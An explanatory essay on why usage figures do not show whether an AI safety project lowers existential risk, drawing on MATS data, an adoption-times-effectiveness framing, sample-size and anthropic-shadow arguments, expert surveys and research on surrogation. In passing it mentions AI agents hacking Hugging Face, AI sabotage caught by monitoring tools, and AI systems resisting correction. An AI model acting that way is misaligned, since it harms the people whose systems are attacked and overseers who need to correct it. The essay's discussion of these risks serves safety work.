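# Measuring whether a new AI safety project reduces existential risk, and what to track instead of usage numbers

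## What is the difference between being used and reducing existential risk?

Existential risk is the chance that humanity goes extinct or permanently and drastically loses its future prospects. One possible source is misaligned AI, meaning AI systems whose goals differ from those their makers intended. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, lists human extinction or permanent disempowerment by such systems among the extreme risks of rapid AI progress, but adds that the nature and extent of these risks are still in dispute.

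AI safety projects try to make an existential catastrophe less likely. Some are research groups that study how to inspect or control AI systems, and some build software tools for those researchers. Fellowships and courses train newcomers, policy groups draft rules for governments, and media channels explain the danger to the public. All of them depend on what other people do with their work. Researchers have to build on the paper, legislators have to pass the bill, and viewers have to watch the video. Adoption is how much people use, read, cite, attend or enact what a project makes. Founders can measure it within weeks of a launch, but they have no way to count averted catastrophes, and a project can be widely adopted without changing the chance of catastrophe.

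### Who founds these projects, and who pays

Many of the best-known founders are researchers who ended up running something. In *AI safety undervalues founders* (November 2025), Ryan Kidd, who helps run the research fellowship MATS, argued that status, pay and office access in the field go to researchers, so people who might have started organisations do research instead. He acknowledged a conflict of interest and called the piece a lot of hot takes. In the comments, he put the number of organisations promoting AI safety at about 150.

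Founders can now find help much more easily than when he wrote, though some of it was already available then. Catalyze's *Introducing 11 New AI Safety Organizations* presented the teams from a London incubator for companies and charities that ran over the winter of 2024/25. Seldon Labs planned a San Francisco programme for 5 to 10 AI security start-ups from January to April 2026. BlueDot Impact's *Incubator Week* gives pairs of possible co-founders five days to try working together and up to $200,000 if their pitch succeeds. Surplus, a three-month incubator for software start-ups, had raised $1.5 million for its first batch when its organiser described it in *Find Funding Fast*. MATS added a track for founders and field-builders in autumn 2026, and Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, will host 3 to 6 founding teams for six months from January 2027.

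Funding for AI safety has also grown a lot. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects more than $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. It also announced *Project Tailwind*, an open call for founders, with grants that start at $200,000 and can exceed $200 million. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, whose figures are often best guesses, expects funding from the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy to rise from $60 million in 2025 to $350 million in 2026, and funding from the OpenAI Foundation to rise from nothing to $250 million. On the government side, UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts total funding for Britain's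 Alignment Project at £27 million.

More money may come from the stock market listing of Anthropic, the AI company behind the Claude models. According to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, the seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, about $112 billion at the listing price. But many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until the following spring, and nobody knows how much of the money will go to AI safety rather than to causes such as global health.

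Many people are about to start AI safety projects with substantial budgets, and most of the early results they can show will be adoption numbers. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* for Tailwind applicants warns that a charity has no rising revenue to show that its work is going well, and that a company's revenue may not track the effect the funder cares about.

### One fellowship, from stipends to risk

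MATS illustrates the steps at which spending money can fail to lower risk. It says it aims to fix a shortage of researchers in AI alignment and security, and it publishes more numbers than most organizations.

Inputs are what a project spends. For its 12-week summer 2026 programme, MATS offered each fellow a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, plus housing, meals, travel and a research manager. According to an unsigned analysis of MATS application data, MATS made about 120 offers, so stipends and computing alone would cost a little over $3 million.

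Outputs are what the spending directly produces, here trained fellows and finished papers. In the call for its autumn 2026 cohort, MATS counted more than 500 researchers and more than 200 papers. Adoption is what other people do with the programme and its products. About 2,200 people applied for the summer cohort, and other researchers had cited the papers more than 12,300 times. Outcomes are changes in what people go on to do. MATS reports that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security, and that 10% have co-founded start-ups in the field that are still active.

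Impact, which comes last, is the change in existential risk that would not have happened without the programme. MATS gives no figure for it.

Citations and the share of alumni working in the field can move separately. The call for the summer cohort, a few months earlier, listed 446 fellows and 7,400 citations. Citations then rose by about two thirds, while the share of alumni working in the field was 80% both times. There is nothing wrong with that, since papers keep collecting citations for years after they are finished. But someone watching only the citation count would have seen a programme growing very fast.

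How much of an outcome counts as impact depends on the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the project. Suppose a fellow finishes MATS and joins a safety research group. If she would have joined it anyway, the fellowship didn't change her career. If she would have joined six months later, it added six months of her work. If the group would otherwise have hired someone else, the gain is only the difference between her work and what that person would have done there, plus the value of whatever that person does instead.

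*MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* reports that 10% of alumni respondents said the programme had brought a publication forward by more than six months, another 14% said one to six months, and 8% said it had made their publication much better. These answers are guesses about what would have happened without the programme. In a later survey, from 2025, 32 of 123 alumni credited MATS with better research or technical skills and 30 with a stronger CV. The difference matters for risk because better skills add something to the field, whereas a stronger CV may only decide which of two good applicants gets the job. The analysis of the 2025 survey cautions that alumni chose whether to answer, that the sample leans towards the successful, and that what they credit to MATS is "not a controlled estimate".

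Nobody can observe the impact of MATS directly, so the job figure serves as a proxy, something measurable that people track in place of the outcome that matters. A theory of change connects the proxy to the outcome by stating the steps through which a project is supposed to reduce risk. For a fellowship, the steps might be that mentoring makes people better researchers, they take safety jobs they would not otherwise have taken, their work yields methods that AI developers lack, the developers use those methods, and a catastrophe becomes less likely. The 80% figure covers only half of the second step, because it doesn't show who would have taken a safety job anyway, and it doesn't measure any of the later steps.

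People who agree on the numbers can still disagree about the later steps. In the discussion under Kidd's essay, a critic claimed that by the end of the programme half of the fellows could not really explain why AI might be an existential risk. Kidd thought this was false, based on his own experience, and pointed out that MATS had accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, and that mentor ratings, placements and coding scores had risen. The critic replied that he would also expect the acceptance rate to fall if the programme had begun to attract people who want well-paid machine learning jobs. Kidd's figures are good evidence that MATS selects and trains capable engineers, but they don't show whether those engineers work on the problems that matter, and the critic offered only impressions on that point.

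### Impact = Adoption × Effectiveness

Luc Brinkman, who runs the AI risk course provider Lens Academy, and a co-author who writes as plex put the distinction into a short equation in March 2026:

Impact = Adoption × Effectiveness

They define effectiveness as impact per unit of adoption. According to a comment under their later post, *Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk*, impact means only reducing the probability of existentially bad outcomes, so other effects on the world do not count, however large.

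Given that definition, the equation must be true, just as a shop's takings must equal the number of sales times the average sale. It is useful because a founder has to estimate two quantities to apply it, while a dashboard shows only one. Brinkman and plex give the example of bananas, which many people buy but which have approximately no effect on existential risk. Effectiveness can also be negative. If a project does more to help AI developers build dangerous systems sooner than to help anyone make them safe, every new user increases the risk.

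Brinkman and plex describe four ways a project can fail. The founders may never start, perhaps because they assume somebody must already be doing the obvious things. They may start and get stuck, for example when their tool has only 12 users six months after launch and adding features changes nothing. They may settle for work that does some good when they could do other work that would do ten times as much. In the fourth case, which Brinkman and plex call hidden failure, the project has users, citations and participants but reduces no risk, and the founders don't notice.

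In the equation's terms, the founders who never start or get stuck have an adoption problem, which they will hardly miss. The founders who settle for too little or fail without noticing have an effectiveness problem, even though their usage figures may look excellent.

Brinkman and plex say they wrote from their own understanding, based on about 80 hours of thinking, reading and writing and 30 conversations with experts and peers. They did no quantitative study. They also say that a small number of projects will produce most of the impact in AI safety, but they infer this from start-ups and from charities in other fields, and offer no data from AI safety itself. The four failures are best read as a practitioner's list of things to look out for, since nobody has counted how many projects fail in each way.

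Brinkman and plex argue that impact is harder to achieve than profit because a company needs only adoption, while a safety project needs both adoption and effectiveness. A commenter reasonably objected that far more people compete for profit than for impact, so the easy opportunities in business are mostly gone, while some in AI safety may remain. Adoption can also be easier for safety projects. Brinkman and plex note that fellowships have no trouble finding participants, and MATS has about 18 applicants for every offer. But accepting a stipend, free housing and a computing budget is much weaker evidence of a program's value than paying for software, which at least shows that the software is worth the price to the customer.

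### Users are not interchangeable

Effectiveness in this multiplication is an average over users, who differ enormously, so it is a mistake to treat it as a fixed property of the product. Three engineers at a frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable AI systems, could use a monitoring tool on the models that might cause a catastrophe, while ten thousand hobbyists could run the same tool on small models at home without affecting anything important.

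*Have an Unreasonably Specific Story About The Future* offers a rough way to estimate the difference. It describes an archery target with the people who can directly bring about the desired result at the centre, and gives a guess that each ring further out is 5 to 10 times less impactful. Suppose the hobbyists are four rings from the centre. If impact falls by a factor of 10 per ring, all 10,000 of them together have as much impact as one person at the centre, so the three engineers matter more. If it falls by a factor of 5, they have as much impact as 16 people at the centre, so the hobbyists matter more. Whether a few well-placed users matter more than a crowd therefore depends on how far the crowd is from the centre and how steeply impact falls with each ring, and the only figures for that fall are one writer's guess.

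The slope matters most when a project grows. Suppose the tool starts with the three engineers, who each contribute one unit of impact, and then attracts the 10,000 hobbyists, who each contribute a ten-thousandth of a unit. Adoption rises from 3 to 10,003 users, while total impact rises from 3 to 4 units. A founder who calculated effectiveness from the first three users and multiplied it by the new number of users would overstate the project's impact by a factor of about 2,500.

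One user can matter more than thousands of others. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that when a swarm of AI agents hacked the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI turned to Redwood Research, a safety research group, as one of two key outside organisations. OpenAI would be only one client on a usage chart, but its request for help put Redwood's work in front of people who could act on it, which a few thousand extra newsletter readers would not have done. This does not prove that Redwood lowered existential risk.

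### A ceiling on every project

The size of the problem also limits how much risk a project can reduce, even if its product is good and its users are well placed. Brinkman and plex argue that a solution can't remove more risk than the problem causes.

Suppose, for illustration, that the total existential risk from AI were 10%. A perfect solution to a problem that causes 3% of that risk would lower the total to 9.7%, even if everyone used it. A perfect solution to a problem that causes 40% of the risk would lower the total to 6%. If a thousand users were enough to solve the smaller problem completely, another million users would not reduce the risk any further.

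The 10% total risk is arbitrary, but the comparison does not depend on it. If the total were 1% or 50%, completely solving the larger problem would still reduce risk about 13 times as much as completely solving the smaller one. A project that solves 7.5% of the larger problem therefore does as much good as one that solves all of the smaller problem.

The ceiling shows only the most a project could achieve. Brinkman and plex say that it also matters how tractable a problem is and how many people already work on it. Suppose a new team could realistically either solve a thousandth of the larger problem or have a one-in-ten chance of solving all of the smaller one. The first option is worth 0.004 points and the second is worth 0.03 points on average, so the team should choose the smaller problem. The ceiling can still rule projects out, because if even complete success would be worth very little,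 gaining more users can't make the project worthwhile.

A more awkward difficulty is that the shares of risk due to each problem need not add up to 100%. The argument assumes they do, with one problem accounting for 3% of the 10% risk and another for 40%. But suppose a catastrophe happens only if somebody builds a dangerously misaligned system and then fails to contain it. If the chance of building one is 20%, and the chance of then failing to contain it is 50%, the total risk is again 10%. Perfect alignment would remove all of that risk, and so would perfect containment, so each problem accounts for 100% of it and the shares add up to 200%.

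When either of two problems could cause a catastrophe alone, the shares of risk removed by solving each one add up to less than the total, because solving one still leaves the other. The gap is small when the risk is low. For example, if two independent and equally likely causes together produce a 10% risk, each has a chance of about 5.1%. Solving either one removes about 4.9 percentage points, so the two shares sum to about 9.7 of the 10 points. Adding the shares produces large errors when the causes have to occur together to produce a catastrophe.

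The ceiling can still be defined as the risk that would disappear if this problem alone were solved and everything else stayed the same, but its size then depends on other people's work. In the example with two failures, suppose that other people improve containment until it fails only 10% of the time. The total risk drops to 2%, so a perfect alignment method can now remove at most 2 percentage points, down from 10. The alignment project's ceiling has fallen by four fifths, even though its product and users have not changed.

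## Why can a project's effect on existential risk not be observed in time?

Suppose the total existential risk is 10% and one project lowers it to 9.99%. If the catastrophe is extinction, that reduction saves about 800,000 lives on average, since about 8 billion people are alive. Yet nobody could confirm, even afterwards, that the project had lowered the risk, and its founders couldn't confirm it early enough to change course.

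### One world, one outcome

An existential catastrophe can happen at most once, and until it does, the count is zero whether the risk is large or small. No one can therefore observe a project lowering its frequency. By contrast, thousands of houses burn every year, so insurers can estimate the chance of a fire and find out whether smoke alarms help by comparing houses that have them with houses that don't.

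We also can't observe what would have happened without the project. Imagine 10,000 copies of the world that differ only in chance events. Without the project, 1,000 of them end in catastrophe, and with it 999 do. Assuming the project never causes a catastrophe itself, 9,000 copies are safe either way, 999 end in catastrophe either way, and the project saves one. The founders live in a single copy and don't know which. They can learn little about the project's effect from whether a catastrophe happens, because a safe world would almost certainly have been safe without the project, and a catastrophe may happen even if the project was excellent.

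Other people's work makes credit harder to assign. Projects' shares of an averted catastrophe need not add up to 100%, just as the shares for alignment and containment did not. If stopping a dangerous release takes a law, a safety test and an engineer who acts on the result, the people behind each can truthfully claim to have prevented the whole catastrophe. Kidd estimates that about 150 organisations promote AI safety, and one yes-or-no outcome is not enough to separate their effects.

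The evidence would also come too late. Only a catastrophe would definitely show that the world's defences had failed, and after an extinction nobody would be left to learn from it. Some existential catastrophes would leave survivors, but by definition they could not recover what humanity had lost. There is no date by which we could confirm that the defences had succeeded, because getting safely through 2030 doesn't guarantee safety in 2040.

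### 141 million histories

A founder who could somehow watch other histories would still need an absurd number of them. Medical researchers face the same kind of problem when they plan a trial and want to know how many patients they need to compare death rates in two groups. Gan (2025), in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, gives a standard formula for the number needed in each group:

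n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of histories that end in catastrophe, 0.10 without the project and 0.0999 with it. The value of z₁ depends on how often the researchers are willing to announce a difference when there is none, and 5% is the usual choice. The value of z₂ depends on the power of the study, which is the chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size. Researchers usually want 80%. For these choices Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, list z-values of 1.960 and 0.842. The calculation then runs as follows:

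- (1.960 + 0.842)² ≈ 7.851
- 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.0999 × 0.9001 ≈ 0.17992
- (0.10 − 0.0999)² = 0.00000001
- n ≈ 7.851 × 0.17992 ÷ 0.00000001 ≈ 141 million

To detect the project's effect, the founder would need 141 million independent histories with the project and another 141 million without it. About 14.1 million histories in each group would end in catastrophe, and the two counts would differ by about 14,000. The gap has to be that large because chance alone would typically make the counts differ by about 5,000.

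The founder would still need too many histories if the starting risk were different. Detecting the same drop of 0.01 percentage points would take about 15 million histories per group if the risk started at 1%, and about 390 million if it started at 50%.

The effect size matters much more, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. Hickey and colleagues point out that halving the effect quadruples the required sample. A project with a tenth of the effect, lowering the risk from 10% to 9.999%, would need about 14 billion histories per group. Even if the whole field of AI safety together cut the risk from 10% to 5%, showing it would take about 430 histories per group, and there is only one history, with nothing to compare it to.

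### Is survival so far a good sign?

Humanity's survival is very weak evidence that a project works. Suppose the chance of surviving the whole period is 90.01% if the project works and 90% if it doesn't. A founder who initially gave the project a 50% chance of working should raise that to only 50.003% after seeing humanity survive the period.

Some researchers argue that survival is misleading evidence even about the total risk, because people can only study the past on planets where people survived. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) illustrates the problem with a supervolcano. Suppose a huge eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a million years, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving one.

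Suppose 500 of 1,000 Earth-like planets had an eruption, and people survived on only 50 of those. With the 500 planets that had no eruption, where everyone lived, 550 planets would be inhabited. Only about 9% of them would have an eruption in their past, although the true chance was 50%, so survivors relying on their histories would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5.

In general, if P is the chance of the event and Q is the chance of surviving it, the factor is (1 − P + PQ) ÷ Q, which grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Nobody can find an event in their own past that would have killed everyone, so Ćirković and colleagues conclude that historical records can't justify any confidence about how rare such events are. They call the catastrophes hidden from observers in this way the "anthropic shadow".

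Thomas (2024) makes the main objection in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. He agrees that survivors should expect to find unusually few eruptions in their past. But survival is also evidence that eruptions are rare, because people seldom last long on planets with frequent eruptions. He argues that the two effects cancel out.

For example, suppose a planet's people have lasted eleven million years and their record shows one eruption. The chance of an eruption per million years could be 1 in 11 or 1 in 2, with a 10% chance of surviving each eruption, as before. People are about 280 times as likely to last that long at the lower rate. Among survivors, a record with exactly one eruption is about four times as common at the higher rate, which is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues describe. Overall, the evidence favours the lower rate by about 70 to 1, and the survivors would also have arrived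 at that rate by simply counting eruptions.

Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies the Earth's record and whose existence never depended on volcanoes. She can clearly treat the long survival of life on Earth as evidence that fatal eruptions are rare. Someone on Earth has the same facts, and Thomas sees no reason for that person to conclude otherwise merely because they could not have observed a record in which life died out. His argument relies on a contested view about how people should reason when they don't know which observer they are, and he expects disagreement about it. Still, the Martian example is hard to rebut, and Thomas seems to have the stronger argument.

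Even so, his result is of little use for AI safety, because it applies only to dangers with a long record. Thomas discusses a calculation by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, who took humanity's age as roughly 200,000 years. Surviving that long is about a million times more likely if the natural extinction rate is 1 in 100 million per year than if it is 7 in 100,000.

Advanced AI has existed for only a few years. Suppose someone thinks the annual risk from it is either 1% or 0.1%, with equal probability. After five years without a catastrophe, they should raise the probability of the lower figure from 50% to 51%. Even that small update assumes that the annual risk stays constant, but next year's systems may do things that no earlier system could. The two sides largely agree on this. Ćirković and colleagues say it is generally difficult to learn about human-made dangers from deep history, and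 Thomas says there is little evidence to use when a catastrophe would be of a new kind.

### Could expert opinion serve as the gauge?

If nobody can observe the risk, founders might instead track what well-informed people believe about it. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. Nine people said 70% or more.

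One project's plausible effect is tiny next to that spread. In the forum discussion *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?*, a guest manager at a grant-making fund made rough estimates of how much two projects would reduce the risk. The manager guessed that a law on training the most capable AI systems had a 4% chance of passing and would cut the risk by one percentage point if it did, so the attempt to pass it would cut the risk by 0.04 points on average. The estimate for one year of research by an average MATS fellow was 0.00016 points. The manager called both estimates terrible, and they could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more. But the gap between 14% and 50% is 900 times the first estimate and 225,000 times the second.

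Averaging over many experts doesn't solve this. The answers had a standard deviation of 24 percentage points, so detecting a fall of a hundredth of a point between two surveys would take about 92 million respondents in each, by the formula Hickey and colleagues give for comparing two averages. Asking the same people twice would remove much of the disagreement between them, but each respondent would then need a stable opinion accurate to a hundredth of a percentage point, which someone who answers "25%" doesn't have.

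More precise estimates from experts would not solve this problem, because experts can't observe existential risk either. A good project will lower their estimates only if they have heard of it and already believe that it helps, so a founder who tracked the estimates would be collecting opinions about the project rather than testing it. The estimates would also change because of new AI models, accidents and elections.

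Some of the spread in the answers comes from the question's wording. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Another didn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences, on reflection, still had a major influence on it. The question covered every cause, so a change in the risk of nuclear war or an engineered pandemic would also affect the answers.

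The median also depends on who is asked. People who attend a summit on existential security have mostly concluded that the danger deserves their time. One critic guessed that the invited group represents about 30% of the thinking on existential risk and AI safety. An earlier forecasting tournament included subject experts and people with strong forecasting records. Excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of their estimates for human extinction caused by AI before 2100 ran from less than one in a million to 37%. That question was narrower than the summit's, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but inviting different people could move the summit's median by far more than any project could.

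The median respondent at the summit also gave a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2033. The organisers defined this as AI able to automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. A founder who shares that forecast has about seven years to find out whether the project is working, while the question about catastrophe will not be settled until 2100.

### What malaria charities can count

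A charity that hands out bed nets also has to worry about both adoption and effectiveness, but other people have already measured how effective nets are. *Insecticide‐treated nets for preventing malaria* (Pryce, Richardson and Lengeler, 2018) reviewed 23 trials with more than 275,000 participants. In five of those trials, with about 200,000 participants, children with treated nets were 17% less likely to die from any cause than children without nets, with an uncertainty range of 11% to 23%.

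The formula that gave the figure of 141 million histories also shows why trials of mosquito nets are possible. Cochrane, which published the review, gives a baseline of 37.8 deaths a year per 1,000 children without nets. A 17% reduction brings that to about 31.4. To detect this difference with the same 80% power, researchers need about 12,700 children in each group. They need more when they give nets to whole villages, as they usually do, because children in one village share mosquitoes. But there are enough children and villages, the deaths occur within the span of a trial, and the villages without nets show roughly what would have happened in the others without nets.

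Researchers could also check whether bed nets worked outside trials. *Net Benefits* (Lim, Fullman and colleagues, 2011) analysed household surveys from several countries and found that wider net coverage was associated with substantially lower child mortality. *African Malaria Control Programs Deliver ITNs and Achieve What the Clinical Trials Predicted* (Eisele and Steketee, 2011) interpreted this as evidence that ordinary programmes were matching the trials. The survey evidence is weaker than evidence from a trial, because places with more nets may also have better clinics, but it agrees with the trial results.

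A malaria charity can estimate its impact by counting the nets that people sleep under and multiplying by a measured effect. The estimate won't be exact, because the trials that measured the effect ran between 1987 and 2001 and mosquitoes can become resistant to insecticides. An AI safety project can count its users, but it can't make a similar estimate because nobody has measured how much each user changes the risk.

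### Feedback from earlier steps

One participant in the forum discussion about charity evaluators argued that work for the long-term future has no concrete feedback loops. A researcher who works on detecting pandemics early thought this was much too strong. He agreed that nobody can use an averted extinction as feedback, but said that projects have earlier steps that can provide it. For example, his team can measure how well it finds known viruses in genetic sequencing data, and whether it can find them again without using data specific to those viruses.

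The first participant conceded that the claim had probably been too strong, but replied that inferring a lower risk of catastrophe from better detection still takes a lot of guesswork. Someone has to estimate how likely the next catastrophic pandemic is to come from a known virus, and how much an early warning would help.

AI safety founders are in the same position. They can't get usable feedback from the final outcome, but they might get it from earlier steps. A team that builds a monitoring tool can find out this month whether it catches sabotage the team has planted, and soon afterwards whether a developer acts on the alerts. The team will still have to argue, without evidence from a trial, that catching sabotage this way makes a catastrophe less likely.

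## Why do founders settle for users, citations and participants?

Founders can't observe existential risk, but they could check earlier steps, such as whether a developer acts on a tool's alerts. Brinkman and plex think many founders never check, and that some of them end up in hidden failure, with a popular project that has no good effect. They base their explanation of what causes hidden failure on start-up practice and conversations with people in the field. Most of the causes are plausible but untested. The exception is the tendency to confuse a measure with a goal, which accounting researchers have studied in experiments.

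### How a project fails without anyone noticing

Brinkman and plex sort the reasons for failure along a spectrum. At one end, a team works on the wrong problem, such as AI fairness, which they think has little influence on existential risk if the core danger is misalignment. Many fairness researchers have other goals, so this is a failure only for someone who took up the work to prevent a catastrophe. In the middle, a team picks the wrong solution, such as interpretability research (the study of what happens inside an AI model) that is technically new but helps nobody make a model safer. At the other end, a team picks a suitable problem and solution but executes badly.

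Any of these can lower adoption, effectiveness or both. Low adoption is easy for founders to notice, because seats stay empty and users stop logging in. They can ask the people who left what went wrong and then fix it.

Users don't complain when a safety tool fails to reduce risk. Suppose two teams build monitoring tools and each gets 400 users. The first tool catches sabotage that developers would otherwise have missed, and the second flags only mistakes they would have found anyway. Both teams get the same number of downloads and the same thank-you notes. The second team's users may be grateful because the tool saves them time. To learn whether either tool catches anything new, someone has to find out what the developers would have caught without it, and nothing on either dashboard would lead the team to check.

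Even bad execution can go unnoticed. A dull course will get poor reviews, but a course that misleads people about the danger may get excellent reviews if it is entertaining.

### Feedback from users arrives first

Start-up books and boot camps teach founders to release something rough, watch how people use it, change it and repeat. Brinkman and plex recommend this too, and tell founders to drop bad ideas quickly and test a project's riskiest assumptions.

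Taken literally, that advice should protect founders against hidden failure, because the riskiest assumption behind a safety project is often that using it will lower risk. In practice, a founder can ask ten users this week whether they like the product, but no user can report whether extinction has become less likely. A team that makes decisions every week will mostly base them on evidence it can collect that quickly, so it gets steadily better at attracting users.

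Eric Ries, whose book *The Lean Startup* popularised this way of working, warned against vanity metrics, numbers that make a start-up look successful but don't help anyone decide what to do next. The usual example is a running total, such as the number of people who have ever registered, which can't fall even if all of them stopped using the product last month. The total citations of a fellowship's papers have much the same problem.

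His remedy is to track numbers that would change a decision, such as the share of new users who come back, compared between two versions of the product. This solves the problem for a company, but only part of it for a safety project. The share of returning users is a good measure of whether people want something, but a team could use careful experiments to raise it for years without making a catastrophe any less likely.

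A company's customers also have to keep paying, which is a check that most safety projects lack. Payment tests a product's value as well as people's interest in it, though only partly, since people also pay for things that harm them or others. The test is weaker for existential risk because customers can't tell whether the product lowered the risk, and if it did, nearly all of the benefit went to other people. Where a grant covers the cost, users don't pay at all.

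In *How profits can drive AI safety*, the investor Geoff Ralston is about as optimistic about markets as anyone in AI safety. His fund backs companies that sell safety and security products, and he compares them with the cybersecurity industry, which he puts at $300 billion. The comparison works for products that protect the buyer, because a small business that pays for defence against hackers suffers if the defence fails and so has a reason to notice. But Ralston also writes that purely profit-driven solutions are unlikely to work against existential threats from misaligned systems. This concession is somewhat more credible because he earns his living from such investments.

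### What funders and colleagues can see

Counts are also easy to show. A grantmaker can quickly compare 2,000 participants with 500, but has to examine each step of an argument to judge whether a course leads people to useful work. Colleagues usually know even less about a project than its funders do. Brinkman and plex warn that all of a founder's friends may think the project is a success while it makes things worse.

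Early funding decisions add to the pressure. BlueDot Impact's incubator decides on funding after five days, when no team can have outcomes to report, so it has to rely on the people, the idea and perhaps some early interest from users.

However, funders' statements don't show that they reward counts. Coefficient Giving tried to look past adoption by warning applicants about revenue, and the guest fund manager did the same by roughly estimating risk reduction. Neither example shows what grantees must report after they are funded, and a funder could care about impact while asking only for attendance figures. There is little public evidence that funders push founders towards counts, though it is reasonable to suspect that they do.

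### Good enough, or too frightening to check

To satisfice is to accept an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. Brinkman and plex think founders do this when they assume their work must be valuable because it belongs to AI safety. Founders who assume this take more users to mean more good, so there seems to be nothing else to check.

Satisficing isn't always a mistake. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, the AI safety strategist Holden Karnofsky advised people to find several options that seem competitive, then choose by personal fit and the energy they feel for the work. Someone who follows this advice also stops looking before finding the best option, but only after comparing the impact of several, which the founder Brinkman and plex describe never did.

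Brinkman and plex's other psychological explanation is motivated reasoning, which means reaching a conclusion because it is comfortable. They fear that a safety founder's strong wish not to contribute to human extinction can stop her from honestly considering whether she might. If she never considers it, she can't take precautions, and so becomes more likely to do the harm she dreads. They suggest that founders first imagine the bad outcome and come to terms with it, and only then judge how likely it is.

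The story is plausible, and Karnofsky seems to share part of the worry. He said in the same interview that people will always be "prone to overestimate how robustly good our actions are". But Brinkman and plex offer it as a fear, without data, and it is hard to test from outside because a founder who looked carefully for harm and found none will sound as confident as one who never dared to look. It would therefore be unfair to attribute motivated reasoning to everyone who is happy with their project.

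### When the measure becomes the goal

A count can also stop being informative because people act on it, which is known as Goodhart's law. *Surrogation*, an essay by The Inexact Sciences on how measures displace goals, uses the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version, in which a measure stops being good once people make it their target.

Founders can settle for these measures without being dishonest. Suppose a founder tries two versions of a course on 100 people each. The first works through difficult arguments about why an AI system might resist correction. Forty people finish it, and 12 of them go on to useful safety work. The second replaces most of the arguments with coding exercises, so that 80 people finish and 6 go on to useful safety work. Within each version, finishing is a fair proxy, because people who finish are more likely to do useful work later than people who drop out.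 But a founder who keeps the version with the higher completion rate will choose the second, even though half as many people go on to useful safety work.

People may also distort a measure on purpose. The Inexact Sciences describes a whistle-blower who told a British parliamentary committee in 2014 that London police were recording robberies as a lesser offence to make the statistics look better.

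The war in Afghanistan offers a closer parallel to an AI safety founder's position. The counterinsurgency expert David Kilcullen pointed out that violence tends to be low both in districts the government controls and in districts the enemy controls. Low violence therefore shows that one side is firmly in charge, but not which side. Similarly, AI developers would widely adopt a tool that made their models safer, but they would do the same with one that only made models cheaper to build.

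Surrogation happens when people using a measure come to treat it as the goal, whereas Goodhart's law concerns the measure itself. Choi, Hecht and Tayler introduced the term "surrogation" in *Lost in Translation* (2012) for managers who forget that a measure only represents a strategy. For instance, a manager trying to make customers happier may start to treat satisfaction survey scores as satisfaction itself.

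One possible explanation is attribute substitution, a theory from psychology. Someone who faces a hard question may answer an easier one without noticing. A founder who asks "Has our course made a catastrophe less likely?" could end up answering "How many people have taken it?"

Choi and colleagues tested this in two experiments on managers' decisions, comparing people paid according to a single measure of a strategy with people paid according to several measures of the same strategy. As they had predicted, surrogation was more common with a single measure. It persisted when they removed the payment, and when they changed the payments so that people lost money by maximising the old measure. These results make it less likely that participants understood the difference between the measure and the strategy and simply wanted the bonus.

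A related experiment shows how hard it is to separate the two. In *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, Akinyele (2019) asked 80 online workers to play the manager of a city's water plant. They chose among nine treatment methods after seeing how much money each would save and how much it would lower the water quality. All nine kept the water within the acceptable range, but poorer water could seriously affect the very young, the very old and the ill. Half the participants received a fixed payment worth $5, and the other half received 20% of the savings.

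Akinyele took a higher-numbered choice as a sign of more surrogation. The average choice was 4.56 with fixed pay and 6.98 with the bonus, a large gap of about one standard deviation. But a participant who keeps a fifth of the savings has an obvious reason to choose bigger savings, even if she never confuses them with good water. The result shows that people respond to bonuses but is weak evidence about what they believed.

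The Wells Fargo fraud scandal raises the same difficulty. The bank wanted long-term relationships with customers and measured cross-selling, the number of its products each customer bought. Staff opened fraudulent accounts. Executives may well have mistaken the sales figure for the relationships, but employees who faked accounts surely knew they weren't building relationships with customers.

Later experiments suggest that surrogation doesn't require financial incentives. The accounting paper *Surrogation: The Roles of Measurement and Cognitive Effort* found that managers surrogated when a measure was merely present, even when their pay didn't depend on it. It also found support for the idea that keeping the measure and the goal separate takes more mental effort than merging them. In a brain-imaging study, *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives*,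 regions that respond more to concrete words than to abstract ones also responded more to phrases about measures than to phrases about strategies. This fits with the mental effort idea and could help explain why a number is easier to hold in mind than a goal, though it doesn't show that anyone confuses the two when making decisions.

### Are founders like the managers in these experiments?

Founders should in some respects be less prone to surrogation. In follow-up work, Choi, Hecht and Tayler found that people who had selected the strategy themselves surrogated less, while deliberating about it without selecting it made no detectable difference. Founders choose their own goal, and most started a safety project because they care about safety. They also have years to notice a mistake, whereas a participant in an experiment makes a few decisions in one sitting.

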